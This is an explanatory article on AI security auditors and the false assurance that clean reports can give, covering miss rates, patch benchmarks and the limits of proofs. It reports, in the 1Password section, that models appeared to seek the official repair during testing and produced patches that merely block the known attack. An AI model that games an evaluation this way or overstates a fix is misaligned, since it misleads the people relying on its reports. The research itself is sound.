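# False assurance from AI security audits of software

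## Software flaws, security audits and what an AI auditor does

In an AI security audit, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, examines software for flaws that an attacker could use. The model, called an AI auditor, may simply read the code, or it may act as an agent, with tools for searching files, running programs and looking at the results. It lists suspected flaws, usually with explanations and often with proposed repairs. AI auditors have found many real flaws that people and older tools had overlooked, some of them decades old. They also produce clean reports, which list no flaws or none that matter. A clean report is harder to interpret than a list of findings because the code may be sound, or the auditor may have missed something and left anyone who relies on the report with false confidence.

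### A small vulnerability

For example, an electricity company might let customers read their bills online. Anna logs in, and her bill's web address ends in 4021. She changes the number to 4022 and sees a stranger's bill, with name, address and bank details. The programmer wrote code to check that the visitor has logged in, but forgot to check that the bill belongs to that visitor.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software break a security rule. The rule here is that customers see only their own bills. When Anna breaks it, nothing crashes, and the page looks exactly like a normal bill.

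Vulnerabilities in widely used software are usually listed in a public register, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), where each has its own number. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers, is CVE-2014-0160. A related list, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), sorts flaws by type. The flaw Anna found falls under CWE-639, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key, which security researchers also call an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The register holds only flaws that someone has found and published, so a program with no CVEs may be well built or may just not have been examined closely.

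### Four ways to look for flaws

The oldest method of finding security flaws is for a person to read the code. A reviewer who knows that bills are private will look at the page that displays a bill and ask where the program checks that the bill belongs to the person viewing it. But large programs run to millions of lines and skilled reviewers are scarce, so much code is never read this way.

Static analysers look for flaws without running the program. CodeQL, the analyser from the code-hosting site GitHub, builds a model of the code and queries it for patterns of vulnerability (Pogorelec, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, 2026). For example, a search page might paste whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor could then type part of a command instead of a search term and make the database run it, a flaw called SQL injection. An analyser that traces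 data treats the search box as a place where untrusted text enters and the database command as a place where that text can do damage. It raises an alert if it finds a path between the two with no safeguard.

A static analyser is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it is poorly suited to finding the flaw in the example of Anna's bill. The number goes into the database command safely, and the command returns the requested bill. The flaw is that the code never checks whether the bill belongs to the person requesting it, and to notice the missing check, the analyser would need a rule that bills have owners. Anthropic, which makes Claude and sells its own AI auditor, says static analysis catches exposed passwords and outdated encryption but often misses flaws in business logic and access control. Anthropic is a competitor of the companies that sell static analysers, but *AI-Driven Code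 Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes much the same distinction between common and complex flaws.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A modern fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, alters them at random, keeps the altered ones that reach parts of the program not yet run, and repeats this millions of times. It is very good at finding memory errors in, say, code that decodes images, and each crash comes with the input that caused it, so the error is easy to confirm. On the electricity company's site, an ordinary fuzzer would request bill 4022, receive a well-formed bill and report nothing, because nothing crashed.

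AI auditors can combine all of these methods, reading names and comments as a reviewer does, tracing data as an analyser does, and writing and running tests. In an interview that Zorz published as *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, says language models are especially well suited to finding inconsistencies, such as an access check that is missing at one entry point but present at similar ones. The flaw in the example of Anna's bill is almost exactly of this kind. AI auditors are somewhat less consistent, however, because two runs of the same model over the same code can find different problems.

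### An AI auditor at work

The auditors from GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic begin by working out what the program is for. Stöckli's team has its agent list the program's components, the points where input can enter and the actions open to users, and record the intent behind most of them. Intent matters because a library may offer command execution as a feature, but in another program the same behaviour is an exploitable vulnerability if it is an unintended side effect and untrusted data can reach it. This information helps build a threat model, which states who might attack, what access they would use and what needs protection. *Introducing Aardvark* describes the same first step for OpenAI's auditor, now called Codex Security. Anthropic's product, Claude Security, drafts a threat model that the customer's team can edit, as Pogorelec reports in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities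 that reappear in code* (2026).

The auditor then chooses which files to examine. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that explores a repository (the store of a project's code and its history) and concentrates on the code most likely to contain vulnerabilities, within a fixed time limit. At the electricity company, the login and billing code would be obvious candidates.

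The model reads the code for the bills page, which fetches a bill by its number. The code for the payments and meter readings pages does much the same, but first checks that the record belongs to the logged-in customer. The bills code does not, which is a reason to suspect a flaw.

The auditor tests the suspicion by tracing the data. The bill number comes from the web address, which any visitor can edit, so the auditor looks for an ownership check between there and the database. A filter may run before every page, or the database itself may block access to other people's records. If the auditor finds such a safeguard, it drops the matter. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes following variables across files and reasoning about which inputs to trust.

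Reading code cannot always confirm a flaw, so some auditors also try to trigger it. In this example, the auditor would start a copy of the site in an isolated environment, create two customers, log in as one and request the other's bill. If the bill arrives, the flaw is real. OpenAI promises this kind of validation for Codex Security "where practical" in *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*. Often it will not be practical, because the program may need a database, a licence key or hardware that the test environment lacks. In Claude Security, the model examines each finding again and tries to prove or disprove it.

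The findings that survive go into the report. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), a Claude Security entry includes the flaw's severity, its likely impact, a way to reproduce it and the model's confidence that it is real. On Stöckli's team, a researcher then validates every report by hand and attaches a working demonstration of the flaw before the report goes to the maintainers, the people who look after the project's code.

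An audit can miss a real flaw at any of these steps. The auditor may never open the file, or may open it and notice nothing wrong. It may wrongly believe that a filter covers the bills page. The test may fail because the copy of the site has the wrong settings, and the final examination may then reject a correct finding for lack of proof. Someone who receives a clean report usually cannot tell which of these happened, if any, although some tools help a little. OpenAI's, for example, shows which files a scan has reviewed. Other weaknesses lie outside the code. CSIS points to system configuration, authentication processes, infrastructure and user behaviour, none of which an auditor can observe in source code.

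### Misses and false alarms

An auditor can be wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a real vulnerability that it does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported vulnerability that is not one. Recall is the share of the real vulnerabilities present that the auditor reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. Suppose that the electricity company's software contains 20 vulnerabilities and that the same auditor examines it at two settings (the counts are invented):

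| Setting | Reports | Real | False alarms | Misses | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every suspicion | 40 | 16 | 24 | 4 | 16/20 = 80% | 16/40 = 40% |
| Report only what survives checking | 10 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 9/20 = 45% | 9/10 = 90% |

The stricter setting is much more pleasant to work with but leaves more than half of the flaws in place. Suppliers still have good reasons to prefer it. Early customers told Anthropic that high-confidence findings are what speed up their work, and maintainers of open-source software are tired of bad reports. In a pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

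Precision is also far easier to measure, because someone can investigate each report and count how many are correct. Stöckli's team can state that maintainers fix 95% of what it reports, which is strong evidence that the reports are worth reading but no evidence about the flaws it never reported. Measuring recall requires a count of every vulnerability present, which nobody has for real software. Researchers therefore test on code whose flaws they already know. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

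### Where people use AI verdicts in late 2026

Developers may most often encounter an AI auditor in a pull request, a proposed change that a developer asks colleagues to accept into the shared code. GitHub made its AI Scan for pull requests generally available on 15 October 2026. Its findings appear as comments beside those of CodeQL and cover languages that CodeQL does not, including PHP. They are advisory and, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), cannot block a merge, the step that adds the change to the program. OpenAI offers a similar review in research preview, and *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) describes the introduction of Claude Security to pull requests.

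Elsewhere, the AI's verdict helps decide whether a change is accepted. OpenAI's command-line tool can fail an automated check when a finding reaches a severity that the team has chosen, blocking the change. Claude Approvals, in beta since November 2026, can approve a change. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, explains that a team writes a policy, which may allow Claude to approve routine changes based on an AI code review and reserve others for a person. Anthropic advises most customers to run it in observe-only mode at first. On Anthropic's own Claude Code team, where AI review is one part of a broader process, the number of accepted changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that developers later reversed fell by more than 40%. These figures are encouraging about quality in general but are weaker evidence about security,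 because developers reverse a change after noticing a problem, and a flaw like the one on the bills page can go unnoticed for years.

Auditors also examine whole programs, sometimes before a release. GitHub's AI Scan for repositories, which offers a standard scan and a deep one, entered public preview on 28 October 2026. Claude Security, in public beta since April, now runs a baseline scan and then examines later changes according to their risk and complexity. By October, thousands of organisations had used it to find more than a million vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic figures reported in KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026). Codex Security had analysed over 30 million changes in more than 30,000 codebases. On 12 November OpenAI added Daybreak Defense Factory, which speeds up the preparation of fixes, and Daybreak Red Team, which automates staged attacks,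 according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d'IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). Many buyers will use these models under another name, because security firms such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz have been building Claude into their own products.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, has received the most public attention. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude found these issues in 25 projects, and that some of them led to fixes in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers. In six months of scanning important projects, Anthropic collected more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which its staff managed to review about 6,000. Partly for that reason, on 8 October it launched a free service, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, which sends the model's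 reports without human review to projects that agree to this. One AI audit, of the data-transfer tool curl, is public, so outsiders can compare it with what people found later.

### When a miss becomes false assurance

Suppose an AI auditor examines the electricity company's site, misses the flaw on the bills page and delivers a clean report. The company had also planned a manual review. The miss does no harm if that review goes ahead and the reviewer finds the flaw. But if a manager reads the clean report and cancels the review, anyone who edits a number can still view customers' bills.

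False assurance is confidence in software's security that comes from an audit's verdict but isn't supported by its evidence. An auditor's error turns into false assurance when somebody relaxes because of the report, whether by cancelling a test, releasing sooner or trusting the software with more sensitive data. An auditor that misses many flaws can therefore be harmless if everyone treats it as an additional check, while even an excellent one can do damage if its clean reports replace every other check. A policy that lets a clean AI review approve a change builds this relaxation into the process, because nobody has to read the review or find it convincing.

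Sometimes an AI auditor reports no flaws because it never ran. GitHub's scan of pull requests does not run on changes from forks, the separate copies through which outsiders usually contribute to open-source projects, and GitHub warns that AI Scan cannot produce findings once a customer's budget leaves no credits. In those cases, a developer may wrongly take the absence of AI comments as a good sign. A report that a flaw is "fixed" can also mislead. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler cites a 2026 benchmark on which the best AI agent correctly repaired 59% of the vulnerabilities, and cautions that a patch can block one known attack and leave the underlying flaw in place.

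How much confidence a clean report deserves is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement turns out true. Claude Security attaches its confidence ratings to findings, so a report with no findings has no rating. Somebody also has to audit the auditors and learn what they miss before customers come to depend on them, which is hard when nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. If the company trusts a clean report and the bills leak, liability determines whether the loss falls on the company, on the supplier of the auditor, or on Anna and her neighbours.

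## What a verdict of "secure" can claim

When an auditor reports no flaws in the electricity company's site, the manager may conclude that the site is secure. That is the strongest of several claims that people make about a program after an audit or a repair. The table below lists these claims from weakest to strongest, and each needs more evidence than the one above it. The flaw in the table is still the one that let Anna read a stranger's bill.

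| Claim | On the electricity company's site | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| This attack no longer works | Anna changes 4021 to 4022 and gets an error page | Someone repeats the attack on the repaired site |
| This flaw is fixed | No other route to the bills, such as a PDF download, avoids the new check, and customers can still open their own bills | An explanation of the cause, attacks by other routes, and tests of normal use |
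| No flaw of this type is present | Bills, payments, meter readings and every other page check who owns the record | A complete list of the places where a check could be missing, with a correct answer for each |
| The program meets a stated property | No customer can ever obtain another customer's records, through this or any other type of flaw | A proof that covers every possible run of the program |
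| The program is secure | Nobody can do anything to the site that the company would want to prevent | None, until somebody lists what the company wants to prevent and who might try it |

The claim that software is secure can be tested only once a threat model defines it as a list of properties, and that list can always be incomplete. For example, a company might include the protection of customers' bills but forget that its login page reveals who is a customer.

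A clean report records only that a particular auditor searched the software and reported no vulnerabilities. That may be a good reason to lower an estimate of the risk, but it does not by itself establish any of these claims.

### Why a flaw is easier to demonstrate than its absence

Anna's changed web address proves that the site has a flaw. Anyone can confirm this by repeating the request, without trusting the auditor or knowing how it found the problem.

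The same holds for much harder flaws. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 344 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. An AI agent receives the source code, the part to examine and the type of flaw, and has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers it. The benchmark runs each input on three versions of the software: the vulnerable one, one with the original fix, and the latest. A language model then judges from the results whether the input triggered the intended flaw. It identified 455 successes, of which 451 were real, and missed 13 others (99.1% precision and 97.2% recall).

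Simpler rules for judging whether an attack had succeeded did worse. On V8, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 caused a crash in 58 cases, but only 49 of those crashes came from the intended flaw. A stricter rule, which requires a crash before the repair and a clean run after it, rejected 204 of the 464 real successes, in some cases because the repaired version still contained a neighbouring bug. So even a working attack needs some interpretation. These flaws produce visible symptoms, such as a report of corrupted memory, but the flaw on the bills page produces none.

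A failed search proves much less. The best agent in the benchmark triggered 201 of the 344 flaws. It produced no working attack for the other 143, even though it was told where to look and what to look for. Writing a working attack is harder than pointing to a suspicious line, so this is not the rate at which an auditor would miss flaws. Still, it would have been wrong to take any of those 143 failures as a sign of sound code. Different agents also often fail on different cases. On SpiderMonkey, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 46 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 29, with only 20 in common.

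Testing can show that a flaw is absent if it covers every possible input. A function that takes one 16-bit number has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in an instant. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is far too many to try. A website's behaviour also depends on its database and on the order of requests. For programs like these, showing that a flaw is absent requires an argument that covers all inputs at once.

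### Blocking an attack and fixing a flaw

The quickest way to test a repair is to repeat the original attack, and many benchmarks do only that. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this test can miss. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, the compiler is supposed to pack long lists of arguments into an array. A wrong number in one condition sometimes prevented this, and mruby then read memory it should not have touched when it ran the program. The developers corrected the condition, while an AI agent instead added a check at the place where the program crashed. The check blocked the known attack, but a similar operation on arrays could still trigger the bad read. Some inputs also passed the check and made the program compute with the wrong arguments without crashing.

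A patch can also stop an attack by breaking something useful. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which crashed on certain mixtures of input types. One possible patch rejects such mixtures, including some that PHP deliberately accepts. This patch blocks the attack and passes PHP's older tests, and fails only a test that the maintainers wrote for their own fix.

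Le and colleagues gathered maintainers' tests of this kind for 112 bugs in 84 projects. The newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time and passed the maintainers' tests about 61% of the time, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*. The maintainers' tests are demanding because a patch may remove the flaw and still fail a test of how they wanted the function to behave. Shen and colleagues measured protection against attacks separately from normal behaviour. Their three best agents blocked the single supplied attack in over 97% of tasks and a range of related attacks in 75–82%. They did both and preserved normal behaviour in roughly half. The researchers had picked flaws whose cause lay away from the crash, so results would probably be better for easier flaws.

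Attackers can also adapt to a patch. *P2Patch* (2026) tested an attacking agent against patches that had just blocked its first attack. In 41% of runs, the agent later got past such a patch with another attack on the same vulnerability, which the researchers confirmed by running the attack. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an AI attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender changed the code, though the rounds were not independent trials because they came from continuing contests. In one round, after a test confirmed that the original attack had failed, the attacker read the patch and found a way around it.

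### The dispute over 1Password's figures

The difference between blocking an attack and fixing a flaw explains much of a public dispute in 2026. The password-manager company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet say they chose flaws whose official repairs touched several files, functions or code paths, which made them hard cases. The models produced 6,480 patches, and the researchers excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked for the official repair.

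1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (August 2026) reports that 26.0% of the remaining 6,080 patches removed the vulnerability, added no new one and left the program's proper behaviour intact. Another 20.1% removed it without adding a new one but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both.

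In September the security firm Trail of Bits published a critique. By Wheeler's account, it found that 86% of patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied attack. A patch can block that attack and still not count toward 1Password's 26.0%, which includes only patches that fixed the flaw, did not harm security and left everything else working. Without that last condition, the share is 46.1% (1Password's first two groups combined). Trail of Bits agrees that blocking an attack falls short of a full repair.

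Even the patches that 1Password counted as fixes were often fragile. More than a third of them blocked the path to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could run commands by sending malicious input to a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input. A correct repair would replace the component with a restricted one. Either change stops the known attack, but a different input might get past the character filter.

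Trail of Bits and 1Password disagree about method. Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings instead of the highest. 1Password wanted to imitate plausible working conditions, in which developers sometimes give bad advice, and acknowledges feedback that its constraints may have limited the tools. The share of clean fixes rose only to 31% with vetted guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance. On those figures, bad prompts account for about five percentage points of the shortfall. The effect may be larger, because *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, cites a figure from the original paper of a 65.0% fix rate with correct guidance.

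The grading is a more serious weakness. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and flyingpenguin cites the researchers' finding that these grades matched their own review only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, 248 of 783 patches reintroduced a known error in which a count is wrong by one. The graders caught 24 of them. The kernel maintainers' first repair contained the same error, and the graders had used that repair as their example of a correct fix. Missed errors inflate the share of clean fixes, while misleading prompts reduce it, so the rate under good conditions could be higher or lower than 26.0%. The paper also lacks a comparison with human programmers, whose repairs can fail too, as the kernel maintainers' did.

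An official repair is thus an unreliable standard for deciding whether a flaw is fixed. Shen and colleagues checked every reference repair by hand and discarded tasks where the repair had not removed the cause of the flaw. Such checks are slow, which is probably why so many benchmarks only repeat one attack.

### Ruling out a whole type of flaw

The next claim, that no flaw of a given type is present, concerns every place in the program where such a flaw could occur. Rice's theorem, proved by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in the early 1950s, shows that no general method can settle such questions correctly for every program. The theorem applies to any question about what programs do when they run, as opposed to how their code is written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

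No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it ever shows Anna another customer's bill. Suppose one could. Take a program that has nothing to do with bills, such as a long search for a number with some rare property, and add a last line that shows Anna her neighbour's bill. The new program leaks the bill if and only if the search ends, so the checker would reveal whether the search ends. The same trick would work for any other program, but Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

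This limit applies to an AI auditor as much as to a static analyser, however capable the model becomes. Any method must give a wrong answer, give up or run forever on some programs. But the theorem covers all possible programs, including very strange ones, so a method might still work on nearly everything that programmers actually write. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is free of a particular type of flaw.

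Designers of analysers can choose whether to accept missed flaws or false alarms. A sound analyser never misses a flaw of the types it covers, provided that its assumptions about the program hold. It achieves this by overestimating what the program might do. Suppose some code divides by *a* − *b*, and the analyser has worked out only that both numbers lie between 0 and 10. In fact *a* is always larger, but the analyser cannot rule out that they are equal, so it gives a false alarm about division by zero. A designer who wants fewer false alarms can let the analyser give no warning in some places where it cannot rule out a flaw, but the absence of a warning there is then no evidence that the code is safe.

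The US standards institute NIST has tested analysers against a strict version of this ideal, the Ockham criteria, described in *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023). An analyser must be sound, it must reach a finding for most of the places where a flaw could occur, and all its findings must be correct. It may leave the remaining places undecided. NIST evaluated two analysers, Astrée and Frama-C, on types of flaw such as writing outside a block of memory, dividing by zero and looping forever, but not on missing ownership checks. An analyser that misses no flaws therefore raises false alarms or leaves some questions unanswered, and its guarantee covers only flaws that someone can define precisely.

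AI auditors that report only confirmed findings make the opposite trade, accepting misses to spare developers false alarms.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof can establish that a program has a stated property in every possible run. Someone writes the property as a specification in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker examines each step of the argument that the code satisfies it. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Outsiders can run the checker themselves without trusting the author, which makes a proof the closest equivalent, as evidence of security, to a working attack as evidence of insecurity.

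A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires the bills page to show each bill only to the customer it belongs to. Even if the proof is flawless, the company can still leak bills if a separate program emails them to the wrong people. The danger is greater when one model writes the code, the specification and the proof, because a weak specification makes the job easier. The model could prove, for instance, that the page always returns a bill that exists, which is true of the page that exposed Anna's neighbours. It could also assume a difficult step instead of proving it. A proof checker accepts both, so a person has to read the specification and the list of assumptions.

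Proofs about a program usually assume that the libraries it calls, the compiler that translates it and the processor that runs it work as expected. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, extracted secrets from correct programs by exploiting how processors predict which instructions will come next.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose developers had proved important properties of programs that run across several computers. Some bugs crashed servers, some returned wrong results to users, and some undermined the guarantees of the proofs. Most of them arose where proved code interacted with unproved code. The researchers found no errors in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, so the proofs had worked for the part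 they covered. A customer told only that one of these systems was "verified" could not have known which part that was.

### What a verdict must state

A useful verdict on the electricity company's site would be much narrower than "secure". It might read as follows (the details are invented):

> On 1 December 2026 an AI auditor examined a test copy of version 3.8 of the customer website, with the same settings as the live site. The audit included the website's database code but excluded the payment library and the servers. The auditor looked for missing ownership checks and SQL injection, assuming an attacker with an ordinary customer account. It ran for six hours, opened 412 of 430 files and found neither type of flaw. This result lapses when the website changes or on 1 March 2027, whichever comes first.

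A manager can identify which software a verdict of "secure" describes from the version, components and configuration tested. Configuration matters because the test copy might have a protective filter switched on that the live site lacks. Certificates under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, also have a stated scope.

The threat model determines what counts as a vulnerability. Of the 137 Linux flaws that Lee and colleagues collected, an ordinary user can reach 98, while the other 39 require special privileges. A company may reasonably ignore some of those 39 if only trusted administrators have those privileges, but not if it rents the server to strangers who have them. The verdict should also state which types of flaw the audit looked for, because a search for missing ownership checks reveals little about stolen passwords.

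The effort spent on an audit matters because a report that records only "nothing found" doesn't show whether the search finished or ran out of time. In the same benchmark, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 67 of the 103 V8 flaws. It solved 61% of those it finished, but only 22% overall. The number of files opened also helps show how complete a search was.

A verdict of "secure" needs an expiry date even if the code doesn't change, because attack tools improve. With the same agent and time limit, GPT-5.4 triggered 134 of the 344 flaws and its successor, GPT-5.5, triggered 201. An attacker can use the newer model on a program that passed an audit with the older one.

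## How often tools miss real flaws

A clean report gives less assurance the more flaws the auditor tends to miss. Researchers usually estimate the miss rate (100% minus recall) by testing the auditor on programs with known vulnerabilities. The estimate depends heavily on which vulnerabilities they choose and what they count as finding one.

### Static analysers on real vulnerabilities

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six analysers, five free and one commercial, on 27 programs with 1.15 million lines of code and 192 known vulnerabilities. Analysers tend to flag the place where the damage happens, which may be several lines from the mistake that causes it, so the researchers looked for warnings anywhere in the affected function (a named block of code that does one job). They scored the tools by four rules.

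| What counts as finding the flaw | Missed by the best analyser | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| Any warning in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| A warning of the right type in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| A warning of the right type in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

The commercial tool, which the researchers do not name, was the best single analyser under every rule. The range of 47% to 80% therefore applies only to that tool, and the other five did worse. The loosest rule is also generous, because a tool that flagged a random fifth of all functions would be credited with finding about a fifth of the flaws.

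Combining analysers found another 21 to 34 of the 192 flaws, because the tools miss different ones. It also flagged another 15% of the programs' 55,203 functions, so somebody would have to look at roughly 8,300 more.

The analysers did best on memory errors and on missing checks for exceptional conditions. They did very badly on 19 flaws that involved unchecked input or the order in which a program does things, and all six together found only two of these when they had to name the right type of flaw. The researchers also counted all 59 flaws in 19 of the programs as missed by CodeQL, because it produced no results for those programs after more than two weeks of running.

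Java analysers do no better. Seven of them together missed 70.9% of the real vulnerabilities they were tested on, even though their makers had written rules for many of the types concerned. Tools also miss flaws of types they don't check for at all. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) reviewed 246 analysers from the research literature and found that most concentrate on a few well-known types, such as injection flaws and memory errors.

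A tool's rule for a flaw can also fail. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, studied 350 errors that the developers of three Java analysers had confirmed and fixed. In 101 of them, the analyser could not handle some feature of the language or a library. Of the 350 errors, 80 were misses and 270 were false alarms. For SonarQube, one of the three tools, 3 were misses and 100 were false alarms. These counts don't show that misses are rare, because developers can see a false alarm and complain, but nothing draws their attention to a miss. *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* (2024) avoids this problem by using artificial Java code in which the researchers knew where every flaw was. After 1.5 million test runs, it reports more misses than false alarms.

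### Why scores on artificial bugs run higher

Many tests of analysers use artificial bugs, which researchers or programs insert into code. The best-known collection is the Juliet Test Suite. Infer, a free analyser from Meta, found on average 79% of the flaws in four categories of Juliet, but was one of the three weakest tools on the real vulnerabilities that Lipp and colleagues collected.

An artificial bug is often a change to a single instruction, such as one that makes a program read one item past the end of a list. The mistake and its effect are close together in the code, and analysers have rules for the pattern. Real flaws can be spread over several files. In CVE-2024-41010, a flaw in the Linux kernel, one file calls a function to mark an object as in use. The call looks correct to anyone who reads only that file. But another file defines the mark as a yes or no, when the code needed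 to count how many parts of the kernel were using the object. The kernel could therefore release the object's memory while something was still using it.

Artificial bugs are not always easy to detect, as the low recall in *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* shows. The difficulty depends on who writes them and how. Hermann and colleagues found that makers of analysers mostly evaluate them on small benchmarks they built themselves, and a high score on one of those is weak evidence of how well an analyser works on other people's software.

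### Fuzzers and analysers find different flaws

Since fuzzers run the program, they might catch what analysers overlook. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, tested this on 112 known vulnerabilities in seven C and C++ programs. They ran five analysers and 13 fuzzers, giving each fuzzer ten runs of 48 hours. An automatic comparison of warnings with known flaws gave this result:

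| Found by | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Fuzzers only | 33 |
| Analysers only | 30 |
| Both | 10 |
| Neither | 39 |

The two methods find almost entirely different flaws, which is a good reason to use both. Adding more fuzzers helps much less, because fuzzers mostly find the same flaws as each other. The best of the 13 fuzzers found 37 of the 43 flaws that they found in total.

The analysers' figures in this table are too high, because the automatic comparison counted a flaw as found if an analyser had issued a warning of a similar type in the right function. Two of the researchers read all 424 warnings in those functions and found that only 35 described the known flaw closely enough for a reviewer to recognise it. By this standard, the analysers found 12 of the 112 flaws, not 40. All 18 tools missed at least 57 flaws, just over half, even if the fuzzers found none of those 12.

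This also casts doubt on the earlier figures. More than half of the 192 flaws in the 2022 study come from the same collection, Magma, and the researchers matched them to warnings in a similar way. The true miss rates of those analysers are probably higher than the reported 47% to 80%.

Fuzzers also miss flaws because they test only the code they run, in the configuration they are given. One PHP flaw in the collection arises only on 32-bit computers. All 13 fuzzers missed it because the researchers had built the programs for 64-bit ones.

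Neither method looks promising for the flaw on the bills page, but how tools rank their findings may also matter. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compares several methods on one Java application and reports that each found vulnerabilities the others missed. Some of these were access-control flaws, as Anna's is, and the tools had labelled them "low severity". A report that left out low-severity findings would have omitted these flaws and made the application look more secure than it was.

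### Tools that flag the repaired code too

Another way to check whether a tool has really found a flaw is to run it again after the repair. If it issues just as many warnings, it was probably reacting to something else. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran this check on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects, dating from 2016 to 2025. They tested three releases each of CodeQL and Infer and one set-up of Semgrep, which matches patterns in code. They counted a case as flagged if the tool gave at least one relevant warning in the files that the repair changed.

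| Tool | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

CodeQL's recall almost tripled between 2021 and 2026, but the last column shows that its newer releases flag more code overall, including repaired code. Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged vulnerable code clearly more often than repaired code, and it still missed nine in ten flaws.

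The test is coarse. A repair may change three lines in a file of thousands, and the file may contain other real flaws, so a warning on the repaired version is not necessarily false. Yet a tool that correctly reports two flaws in a file gets no credit when the developers fix one of them. A closer check did not improve the tools' results much. The researchers examined the projects in which a tool's score had fallen most from one year to another. Among the credited findings in those projects, 6 of 39 from CodeQL and 2 of 620 from Infer touched a line that the repair changed.

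The study also compared how tools scored on matched samples of earlier and later code from the same projects. The 2024 release of CodeQL scored lower on the later code, while two releases of Infer scored higher, so analysers do not seem to go out of date at a general rate.

The most worrying result for anyone who relies on clean reports is that some runs went wrong unnoticed. In 79% of the Semgrep cases, the output included messages about code the tool could not parse or rules that timed out, yet every run reported success. In 109 cases, Semgrep scanned no files and reported zero warnings, which a developer who saw only the final count would have taken for a clean report.

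### Language models in paired tests

A paired test applies the same idea to language models. The model receives a piece of vulnerable code and, separately, the patched version, and must classify each as vulnerable or not. On the electricity company's site, the pair would be the bills page without the ownership check and the same page with it. The two are nearly identical, so the model has to detect the check to get both right. A model that relies on general appearance, such as the presence of database commands, will give the same answer for both.

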